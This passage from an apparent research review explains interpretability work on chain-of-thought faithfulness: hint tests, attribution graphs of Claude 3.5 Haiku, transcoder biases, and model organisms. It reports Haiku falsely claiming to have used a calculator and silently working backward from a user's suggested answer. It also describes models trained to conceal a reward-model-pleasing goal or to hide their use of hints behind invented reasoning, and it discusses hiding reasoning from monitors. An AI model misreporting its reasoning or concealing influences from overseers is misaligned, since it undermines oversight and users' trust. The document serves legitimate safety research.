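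Hint tests are now one part of larger evaluations. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six tests in which a second model reads the chain of thought, but not the final answer, and predicts something about the outcome. One test uses answer hints. In another, the second model must detect whether the prompt encouraged deliberate wrong answers, and in a third it must identify the theorems the first model applied.

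All these tests compare text with behaviour. They can show that a hint changed an answer but not how, and a hint test covers only the influence a researcher planted. With an attribution graph, researchers can compare one line of a chain of thought with the computation that produced it.

### Three arithmetic problems

Lindsey and colleagues compared the stated reasoning with the internal computation in three chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose problems where they already had a good idea of what they would find.

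In the first case, Haiku had to compute the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem. It can do this, and its text gives the correct value. The graph shows the same step, with features for the square root of 64 leading to the digit 8. The prompt also included an answer suggested by the user. When the researchers changed that suggestion to test their interpretation of the graph, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always computed 8 and finished with the correct answer. They do not report suppressing any features for this prompt.

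The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute, at least not directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which is false because it had none. The graph shows no sign of any other calculation, which suggests that Haiku guessed. This is weaker evidence than a visible path would be, because error nodes can hide steps. For instance, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model might have favoured some digits because cosines tend to fall near 1 or −1. They report no intervention for this case, and with no path in the graph there was little to suppress.

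The third problem used the same cosine, but the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the research, reports that the prompt also asked the model to check the solution. The problem multiplies the cosine by 5, so an answer of 4 requires a cosine of 0.8, which is the value Haiku wrote.

In the attribution graph, features for the user's "4" combined with features for "5" and "divide by 5" to activate a feature group for 4 / 5 → 0.8, which supported "say 8". Haiku therefore got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, although its written reasoning finds the cosine first and then multiplies it by 5. Someone checking with a calculator could easily miss this, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755 and 0.8 looks like a rough rounding of it.

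The researchers then suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made an answer starting with 8 less likely, as expected for features so close to the output. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the answer away from 0.8. The "4" result matters most because it links the supposed cosine to the user's suggestion.

They also changed the suggested answer, as they had for the square root. This time Haiku consistently wrote a chain of thought that ended at the suggested answer. This is strong evidence, independent of the transcoder, that the suggestion determined the result. The graphs showed how it did so, and predicted from a single example of each problem that the suggestion would change the outcome for the cosine but not for the square root.

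The graph does not show why Haiku used the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy or to using hints play a role, but the decision probably involves where the model attends, which their graphs hold fixed.

Making a graph for every line of a long chain of thought would take far too much work, so researchers have tested whether unfaithful reasoning leaves internal signs that a classifier could detect automatically. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes, small classifiers that read the residual stream, to recognise when a model had moved to a hinted option without acknowledging the hint. The probes did as well before the model had written any reasoning as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and they did better than it once the reasoning was written. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising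 Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier on layer-by-layer readouts at each token. These readouts also indicate where the reasoning starts to go wrong.

Running these probes takes much less work than reading a graph. However, a probe can succeed by detecting anything that accompanies silent hint use, even if it is not part of the cause. Probes trained on hints may also miss other kinds of influence.

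### How Haiku explains its addition

Haiku can also misdescribe its computation without a hint. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the school method of adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carrying the 1, and adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

Haiku could have used one method for the bare "calc:" prompt and another in conversation. To check, the researchers made a new graph for the "95" in the conversation and found the same features for the last digit and approximate size. Even if the replacement model misrepresents how Haiku adds, the rival trigonometric account has no carried 1 either, so the mismatch between Haiku's explanation and its computation remains. The error nodes could contain an undetected carrying step, though the graph shows no sign of one.

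Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights towards whatever produced the right digits, which led to the parallel paths. It learned explanations by imitating text in which people explain sums by describing carrying. Nothing in this process would make the explanation depend on the circuit. This account is simpler than supposing that Haiku knows its real method and hides it.

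If this is right, Haiku is not withholding a more accurate explanation, and it would describe carrying the 1 even if it had memorised the answer. Researchers could test this by disabling the last-digit path while Haiku answers and checking whether its explanation changes. Attention could in principle let Haiku report its earlier computation accurately, but it would have to learn to do so, and training on human explanations does little to encourage this.

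Haiku wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, recommends thinking of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning than as a narrative about the model's reasoning. A single line can be useful as a scratchpad and still describe the reasoning inaccurately. When Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the next step used the number, so the line was part of the calculation even though it was wrong about where the number came from.

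### Omission, invention and deception

A hint test supports a short argument:

1. Adding the hint changes the answer, so the hint influenced it.
2. The chain of thought does not mention the hint.
3. The chain of thought therefore leaves out something that influenced the answer.

For the first step, researchers have to compare rates over many questions because a model may give different answers to the same question by chance. The second step depends on a classifier or a person recognising a mention. If both steps hold, they show only that the text is incomplete.

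Every chain of thought is incomplete in some way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a position paper, argues that chains of thought can mislead people who treat them as explanations. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) reply that a chain of thought is not shown to be unfaithful just because it lacks hint words. In the 2025 version of their paper, for some models, at least half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test counted as faithful by another measure. Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the measured unfaithfulness to incompleteness.

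This is a fair objection to calling all such text false. It is less reassuring for oversight, because what the text omits may be what a monitor is looking for. If a model used an answer it had obtained without authorisation, giving a valid derivation of that answer doesn't make the omission harmless.

Invention is a separate failure, in which the text describes a step that never happened. The clearest example is Haiku's claim to have used a calculator. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making something up without regard for whether it is true. The backward calculation combines invention with omission, because Haiku presented 0.8 as the result of finding a cosine and left out that it came from the user's answer.

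A false or incomplete statement is deceptive only if the model represents what influenced it and leaves this out because of the effect on the user. Neither the hint tests nor the three graphs establish this. The features reported in the backward calculation concern 4, 5 and division, not what the user will believe.

The pattern of omissions isn't clear evidence of intent either. A model that hid embarrassing influences should mention the unauthorised-access hints least. R1 did mention them less often than other hints, but Claude mentioned them more often. Young cites a study in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time across 445 logic puzzles. Perhaps the model has to resolve the conflict when a harmful hint contradicts its own working, but has nothing to discuss when a helpful hint agrees with it.

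Young's keyword searches found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The information was available to them, since they had just written it down. But a final answer normally leaves out most of the working, so ordinary summarising could produce much of the gap.

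Researchers could get better evidence of intent by changing who the model expects to read its reasoning. If it mentioned a hint when it expected no reader but omitted the same hint when it expected a monitor, summarising would not explain the difference. Researchers could then look inside the model for features representing the use of the hint, the reader, or an unstated suspicion of being tested. Suppressing those features should make the model mention the hint again. If it didn't, the researchers would have identified information in the model without explaining why it omitted the hint.

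A model that deceives in this way would need enough control over its chain of thought to leave things out on purpose. OpenAI found that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling theirs when told to, and took this as a sign that they might be unable to hide their reasoning from a monitor. AISI has since reported that newer models are better at it. However, across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between control and monitorability depended on which tests the researchers compared. A model's ability to omit something on request is also no evidence that it did so unprompted, which is one reason to study models deliberately trained to hide their use of hints.

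## Tests on models whose hidden computation is known

Nobody has a correct version of the Dallas graph to check it against. Researchers can intervene on Haiku and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts, but a graph that leaves out half the steps can still pass that test. To find out what graphs leave out, they need models whose computation they already know.

To test a method on a model whose hidden computation is known, researchers can write the weights of a small network by hand, use a circuit that others have already worked out neuron by neuron, or train a language model to keep a secret. Hand-built networks provide the most reliable reference for checking results, but they least resemble production models. With a model trained to keep a secret, researchers know what it does and roughly why, but not which weights are responsible.

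### A network with two steps

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Georg Lange and colleagues (2026) built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer computes four intermediate values:

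e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them into the answer:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are both ReLU(−3) = 0. The second layer gives i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the expression is true. If d changes to −1, it equals c, so h drops to 0 and i becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The second layer computes i from e, f, g and h, so the network fails if something stops these values from reaching it.

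Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, no second-layer features were active. Eight first-layer features produced both layers' outputs, acting as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and the other four respond when one of the XORs is false. On the input worked through above, only one feature is active, and it writes the intermediate values to the first layer's output and the final answer to the second's.

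An attribution graph for this CLT would therefore run from the four inputs through one feature to the answer, omitting the real second step. The usual scores would not detect the omission. Because reconstruction is perfect, the error nodes are empty, and the completeness and replacement scores would both be 1.

PLTs trained on the same network recovered the correct mechanism. The second-layer feature read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the expression was true. The PLTs could also have learned a wrong mechanism, because a, b, c and d were still in the residual stream that the second layer read.

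Merging layers is fine when the later ones only strengthen what earlier ones wrote, as with the Copenhagen features. It is a mistake when a later layer depends on what an earlier layer wrote and turns it into something different. Lange and colleagues propose testing for this by blocking what passes between the two layers. If the behaviour persists, the layers were only reinforcing each other; otherwise, the computation had two steps.

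### Why the shorter route is cheaper

Both descriptions of the Boolean network reconstruct it perfectly, so the sparsity penalty decides which one training finds. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the norm of all its decoder vectors joined together. Suppose a feature writes a vector of norm 1 to each of four layers:

- joined: √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2
- added up separately: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4

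Writing to one layer has a norm of 1, and writing to the other three as well adds only 1 more in total. Three new features with decoders of the same size would add 3. Each further layer adds less than the one before (the fourth adds 2 − √3 ≈ 0.27). Some first-layer features have to be active because nothing else can reconstruct the first layer's output. Extending them to later layers therefore increases the penalty less than activating new features there. Top-K CLTs have no penalty on decoder norms, so extending a feature adds no penalty in them.

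The loss does little to discourage a shortcut as long as the dictionary has room for its features. With n pairs of inputs joined in this way, 2ⁿ inputs make the expression true, and a one-step lookup table needs a feature for each. That is 4 features for two pairs and 1,024 for ten. But the penalty applies only to active features, and only one of these would be active at a time. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may become infeasible in larger problems, which would force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps.

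### A memorised point in a single layer

PLTs are more constrained, because each one starts from the real residual stream and has to reproduce the layer's true output after a single nonlinear step. This limits how far its mechanism can differ from the layer's. But *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) showed that even a transcoder for one layer can learn a mechanism that the layer doesn't use.

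The original network in this case takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random sparse vectors finds almost exactly these features, two for each entry. Olah then made one particular point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature for it, which contributes

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

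where λ and b are numbers set by training. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the feature's activity at p is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so it outputs p, which is the right answer. It does this with one active feature where the honest solution needs three. The three ordinary features had rotated slightly so that they stayed off at p.

The original network treats p like any other input. Raising x_1 by 0.1 changes only y_1 in the network, while the memorising feature raises y_1, y_2 and y_3 by 0.1 each. A graph for this input would therefore list x_2 and x_3 among the causes of y_1, although neither affects y_1 in the network.

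The amount of memorisation depended on how often the point was repeated multiplied by how strongly training penalised activity. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as legal notices and famous quotations. Language models probably memorise some of them too, and in those cases a memorising feature is correct. But the feature looks the same whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

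Olah also tried a remedy, which he presents as preliminary. The nudge shows that the network and the transcoder have different Jacobians (tables of derivatives) at p. Adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss removes the memorising feature in the toy model, though some remaining features stay slightly rotated. Computing the full Jacobians for a real model would take a lot of computation, but comparing how the two layers respond along random directions gives the same result on average.

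Features with large weights and very low activations can partly defeat this test, because they change the Jacobian a lot but add little to the penalty. An exact match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects its Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small, unrelated ones. A good transcoder should leave out those nine. The similarity of 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in Gemma 3 4B is therefore weaker evidence against the transcoder than it seems, although superposition doesn't obviously explain why nearly all of that similarity came from features that copy single neurons.

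### Circuits that others had already worked out

Researchers know all or much of the right answer for a few models that fall between toy networks and full language models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders on a transformer whose true features are known. The transcoder had a lower reconstruction error (0.01, against 0.038 for the autoencoder), and its output directions were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465. These results support the choice of transcoders, but a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is large for a transcoder that reconstructs 99% of the signal.

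GPT-2 small, a real language model, has a known mechanism for ending sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced much of this mechanism to particular MLP neurons, which suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether a CLT would find the same mechanism. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, and then varied the starting year to see how each influential feature behaved.

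Many of the features were relevant, and researchers found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. They were also messier than the neurons:

- One promotes years above about 12, and particularly above 60, almost regardless of the starting year.
- One has an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14.
- One has an effect only when the starting year is 11.
- One promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, yet ranks 14th of 137 by influence.

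The neurons respond systematically to the starting year, whereas some of these features look like entries in a lookup table. A reader of the graph could reasonably but wrongly conclude that GPT-2 stores special cases for each year. Goodfire notes that it chose the features from a single prompt, which favours features specific to 11. Combining several prompts might show the computation more clearly.

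A similar comparison for addition gave better results. Earlier work had located much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B in 28 neurons of one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for their counterparts in two public PLTs. In the larger one, 87 features write to the same part of the residual stream, and 63 of these closely match the known neurons. Switching off the 28 neurons cuts the model's addition accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Removing the contribution of the 87 features cuts it to 30.6%, so the transcoder captured most of the mechanism.

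They regard the other 24 features as artefacts of training, because removing only those had no noticeable effect. This conclusion may be premature, because the 24 seem to matter once the other 63 are gone. Accuracy was 75.2% after removing only the 63, but 30.6% after removing all 87.

### Signs of the bias in language models

The Boolean network shows that a CLT can collapse two steps into one. For language models, the evidence is indirect because the true computation is usually unknown. If CLTs also collapse steps in language models, early layers should have unusually many active features and receive unusually high attribution in the graphs.

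Lange and colleagues found the first pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on the same text, with 10,000 features per layer, and summed the PLTs' losses over all layers so that the two setups matched. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, so the skew comes from the CLT rather than from GPT-2's activations.

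The Gemma 2 2B test used graphs from several dozen prompts, including memorised texts, hand-written sentences and ordinary web text. It measured what share of the positive edge weight behind the top prediction came from features up to each layer. With PLTs this share rose roughly linearly through the network, while with the CLT, features in the first two layers accounted for nearly all of the weight. This comparison is looser than the one for GPT-2 because it used existing transcoders that different groups had trained.

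A good CLT should produce some skew, because it should count a repeated feature only once, at its first layer. These measurements don't distinguish a feature that really persists for ten layers from a shortcut that skips ten layers, so we can't use them to determine how much of the skew is error.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the weights of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how much of each feature's decoder goes to later layers and how closely its encoder matches a real neuron. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly summarises computation spread across several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

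The skew is also not universal. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that in CLTs for image models, each layer's reconstruction depended most on features from nearby layers. The difference could come from training choices, the kind of data or the depth of the model's own computation.

### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The MIT licence, a short software licence, appears in many code repositories. After its phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The model may have memorised the sentence, used its general knowledge of grammar and licences, or both.

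The PLT graph shows two groups of features that together favour "sell". The first promotes forms of the word "sell". It receives input from features for software licences and for the "and/or" construction, along with some direct connections from the licence's own words that may reflect memorisation. The second responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

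The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell" and another that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both get most of their input from features in the first two layers, which identify single words or are active on nearly everything. If the graph is right, the model looks up a memorised sentence and doesn't use general grammar.

Lange and colleagues checked whether the present-tense features that the CLT lacked were real. They generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Moderately suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a licence that the researchers had made up, suppression similarly switched the prediction to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

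The made-up licence matters most, because the model can't have memorised it. Gemma evidently has a direction that governs verb form in lists, and a CLT feature tied to the MIT licence couldn't account for it. This is good evidence that the CLT graph left something out, but weaker evidence about how much grammar contributes to "sell" on the original licence, since steering along a verb-form direction might change the word's ending even if the model had produced the word from memory.

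Lange and colleagues concede that the PLT may be wrong. Gemma could be using a shallow lookup table that the CLT describes correctly, while the PLT adds intermediate steps that the model doesn't perform. Olah's memorising feature shows that PLTs can represent computation that isn't in the model, although in that case the error was too much memorisation rather than too little. Because Gemma's actual computation is unknown, the comparison shows only that at least one of the two graphs is seriously misleading.

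### Objections and proposed fixes

When the researchers posted their work online, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example. It isn't hard to construct one by hand. Consider four one-step features of the form

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one feature for each choice of signs. Their sum equals i on all 16 inputs that the Boolean network was designed for. Now let a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0. The real network computes e = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 and then i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. All four one-step features give 0. This is not the CLT that the researchers trained, but it shows that a copy can be perfect on its training data and wrong just outside it.

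Lange agreed that such a test would be interesting but thought that faithfulness requires more, because two different methods can give the same answer on every possible input. The reader replied that the difference mattered to them only where it led to wrong predictions. That seems reasonable for most engineering purposes, but not for unverbalised reasoning. There, people want to know the intermediate step, so a copy that reaches the answer without it is no use to them, however well it predicts.

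Another reader asked whether it matters which circuit a CLT shows if a one-layer version can reproduce the network exactly, and suggested that the licence example might be one feature this CLT happened to miss. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solved the task, and that the loss encourages it to miss middle-layer features in general. The toy model and the GPT-2 measurements support that, but the licence is a single example. Lange also said the team couldn't explain why CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which ought to be the easiest case for a lookup table.

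Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is to sum the decoder norms across layers instead of taking the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors, so that writing to four layers gives a penalty of 4 rather than 2. They had not tested it. A reader who had tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers, and found the penalty harder to tune.

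The tanh in the usual penalty may explain this result. With an activity of 1 and c = 1, the joined norm gives tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 and the summed norm gives tanh(4) ≈ 1.00, so switching between them hardly changes the loss. Applying tanh to each layer's norm before summing would give 4 · tanh(1) ≈ 3.05, a much stronger incentive to use separate features where the model has separate steps.

A second proposal limits each feature to a window of, say, five layers. Shortcuts could still occur inside a window, but not from the bottom of the network to the top. Training would also take much less compute, because the CLT for an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. Another suggestion is to penalise uneven numbers of active features across layers, though this could make a CLT learn spurious features for layers that do little. A further suggestion is to reward features that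 track the activity of real neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have tested something close to the last idea, though only for PLTs. They started each feature's encoder at the input direction of a real neuron instead of at random. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 92% of the trained features then had an encoder resembling a neuron's, compared with 11% from random starts. The transcoder's responses to small changes also matched the original layer's more closely, and training reached the same loss sooner. But in some of their ordinary runs, many features barely moved from their random starting points, so the features that started at neurons may still resemble them only because training barely moved them.

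Until a fix is shown to work, the bias affects how to read existing CLT graphs. An intermediate step that appears in a graph, such as Texas in the Dallas graph, is more believable because training favours leaving such steps out. For the same reason, a graph with no intermediate steps is weak evidence that the model took none.

### A model with a hidden goal

Hand-built networks have no hidden goals, so testing whether graphs can expose one requires a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known trait. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made one from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the goal of getting high scores from reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training.

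The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases. It began to act on the others too, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of satisfying reward models and not only a list of habits. The researchers also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it did not disclose them when asked.

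The team that ran the Haiku case studies then trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model. Its training data included the documents about the invented study but no conversations. One feature was active almost only on text about the study or its biases. But when 100 short questions and statements were formatted as conversations between a human and an assistant, this feature was active in all 100, whatever the subject. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were also far more common in conversations.

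Attribution graphs showed what these features did. When the model had finished a one-line poem and was about to add a verse about the poem, the bias features received most of their input from features for the conversation format and for AI. Together with features for poetry, they activated features for adding an afterthought to a finished text. The researchers then suppressed the bias features in the model itself:

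| Biased behaviour | Trained directly? | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advice to call 9-1-1, after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advice to vote, after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming chocolate as the best soup ingredient | Yes | "chocolate" | "vegetables" |

In the chocolate graph, the route through the bias features was weak, and most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. Direct training had apparently built chocolate into the model's handling of recipes, alongside the more general habit of pleasing reward models. So two outputs that seem to come from the same hidden goal had rather different causes, which the behaviour alone would not reveal.

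The graphs revealed a representation of reward-model biases that the model would not state. The representation was active in every conversation tested and helped to produce specific, odd additions to the answers. Suppressing it changed the behaviour, including behaviour that nobody had trained directly, which makes this a stronger result than finding the representation alone.

The researchers already knew the model's goal, so this did not test whether they could discover an unknown one. They had the documents that described the goal and knew which answers were biased. They could recognise a feature for the Oxford study because they knew the study existed, and the CLT had been trained on the same documents. An investigator studying a production model would see a feature that is active in every conversation, probably among many others like it, and would have no particular reason to suspect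 it. Auditing games test discovery by having investigators look for a goal they have not been told about, and researchers have since played them with newer tools such as natural language autoencoders.

### A model that hides its use of hints

In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar made a model organism for the problem studied with hint tests. They trained instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to use answer hints in multiple-choice questions without saying so. The trained model answers 98% of questions correctly with a hint and 38% without one. Its chain of thought never mentions the hint and gives plausible invented reasoning instead, so it clearly leaves out something important.

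They then tried to detect the change without training new CLTs, by applying Gemma Scope 2's CLTs for the original Gemma 3 1B to the retrained model unadjusted. A CLT reconstructs the computation it was trained on, so retraining may have added something new wherever the reconstruction suddenly gets worse. An auditor with access to both versions of a model could do this before knowing what to look for.

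The CLTs' reconstruction did get worse after the retraining, mainly in layers 20 to 23. Two features, one in layer 12 and one in layer 15, were active on every prompt tested in the retrained model and never in the original, so they may be part of the hiding mechanism.

But the CLTs could not distinguish the use of hints from harmless changes in answer format. The hint-specific signal was about a tenth of the total change. An auditor would have learned that training had altered the late layers, but many harmless updates do that too.

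Singhal and Kumar also found almost the same pattern of reconstruction errors for correct and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971. They conclude that the model learned a general concealment mechanism that does not depend on the hint's content. Their finding about format suggests a simpler explanation. If nine-tenths of the change is unrelated to hints, the two patterns would correlate strongly even without a concealment mechanism. The same explanation could apply to the two candidate features, since a feature for the new answer format would also be active on every prompt.

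Researchers could separate these explanations by training a second model in the same way and on the same answer format, but rewarding it for mentioning the hint. Any difference between the two models would then come from the hiding, and suppressing the two features in the first model should make it mention the hint or stop using it.

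## Studies over many prompts and other models

Measuring how common a mechanism is requires hundreds or thousands of graphs, too many to read by hand. Researchers therefore reduce each graph to a list of numbers, search all the graphs for one kind of feature, or have a language model read them. Most of this work uses PLTs or plain neurons instead of CLTs, and studies open models that are small by current standards.

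### Predicting errors from graphs

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the graphs of wrong reasoning steps differ from those of correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote chains of thought for Boolean expressions, single-digit arithmetic, and word problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The final dataset had about 290,000 steps, each labelled correct or wrong.

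A larger language model judged every step. A program also checked the Boolean and arithmetic steps, and the researchers kept only those where the model and the program agreed. They dropped everything after the first mistake in a chain, because a later step can be a valid calculation on a wrong number. Errors made up 0.2% of the Boolean steps, 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the steps in word problems.

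They built the classifier in four stages:

1. Replace every MLP layer with a PLT that has 131,072 features and keeps the 128 most active ones on each token.
2. Compute an attribution graph at the last token of each step, and prune it to the nodes and edges behind about 80% of the influence.
3. Reduce the graph to a fixed list of numbers.
4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from those numbers whether the step is wrong.

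The numbers include the count of active features in each layer, their average and highest activity, the amount of influence that starts at error nodes, the density of connections, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. They don't include any information about what the features represent.

The main score is the probability that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%. The baselines used the model's output probabilities or its internal vectors.

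| Tested on | Best baseline | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.8% | 75.9% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 65.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 69.6% | 92.5% | 55.1% | 90.5% |
| Word problems | 62.6% | 44.4% | 57.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

The classifier beat every baseline on the kind of problem it was trained on, but it is still far from a usable error detector. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps containing 120 errors, it would catch 114 of the errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computation to serve as a practical checker, and present it as a scientific instrument.

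The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on Boolean expressions, it did worse than guessing on word problems. Training on all three tasks recovered most of the lost accuracy, so one classifier can learn several patterns of error. But the results show little sign of a pattern common to all faulty reasoning, so an auditor would need labelled examples of the kind of failure they want to detect.

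It is less clear how much the graph itself contributes. The list of numbers includes the probability of the most likely next token, which can be computed without a graph. Removing all the measures of the graph's shape, such as density and path length, lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5% to 90.9%. Removing the statistics on how active and influential the nodes are lowered it to 88.3%. The probes used as baselines also seem weak. The linear probe scored between 53% and 56%, and on two of the three tasks it worked best on the token embeddings, before the network had computed anything. A better probe might have narrowed the gap.

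A graph computed at the last token of a finished step traces what the model is about to write. Any error in the step is already in the text by then, so the graph may reflect the model's response to the mistake instead of its cause. Graphs from the last token before the step avoid this problem. They scored 86.0% on arithmetic and 68.7% on Boolean expressions, lower than the graphs from finished steps but still above the baselines, and did equally well on word problems.

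The researchers also corrected two errors by changing one feature in each case. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama added 5 and 9 and then multiplied 7 by 14, although it should have added the other 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the step's graph contained an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model subtracted 41 from −1. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead.

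Two chosen examples can't show that the patterns the classifier detects cause errors in general. Switching off a last-layer feature for multiplication makes the model less likely to write a multiplication, whatever caused the mistake. A stronger test would apply one rule to hundreds of flagged steps, and also to steps the model got right, then count how many answers improve and how many get worse.

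Even a perfect error detector would reveal little about unverbalised reasoning. The step 7 × 14 = 98 was the wrong one to take, but the model wrote down exactly what it did. A chain of thought can also be correct throughout and still omit the hint that determined its answer. Researchers could train the same kind of classifier on steps labelled by whether the model silently used a hint. The existing classifier transfers badly from arithmetic to word problems, so it is unlikely to detect silent hint use without such training.

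### Planning in models of different sizes

The rabbit couplet left open how common planning is and which models can do it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for it in five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. By their definition, a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that does both of the following:

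- It causes the model to write that word or concept later than the next token (forward planning).
- It causes the model to write a lead-in that suits it (backward planning).

Some earlier studies counted a model as planning if a probe could read a future word from its activations. But a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Forward planning, where the model represents a future word and needs that representation to write it, isn't enough either. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "The capital of Texas", and need that representation to write "Austin" two tokens later. It would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the word before "Austin".

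The simplest test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model should continue with "an" only if it is going to write "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where that was correct, which is easy because "a" is much more common. Where "an" was correct, the two smallest models never wrote it, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, and the largest did more than 80% of the time. In a similar task, models smaller than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use the answer early enough to choose the verb.

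In the graphs, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an". To find such planning features automatically, the researchers selected features that were active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had it in at least 5 of their 10 most strongly activating texts. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts where the model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features did not help.

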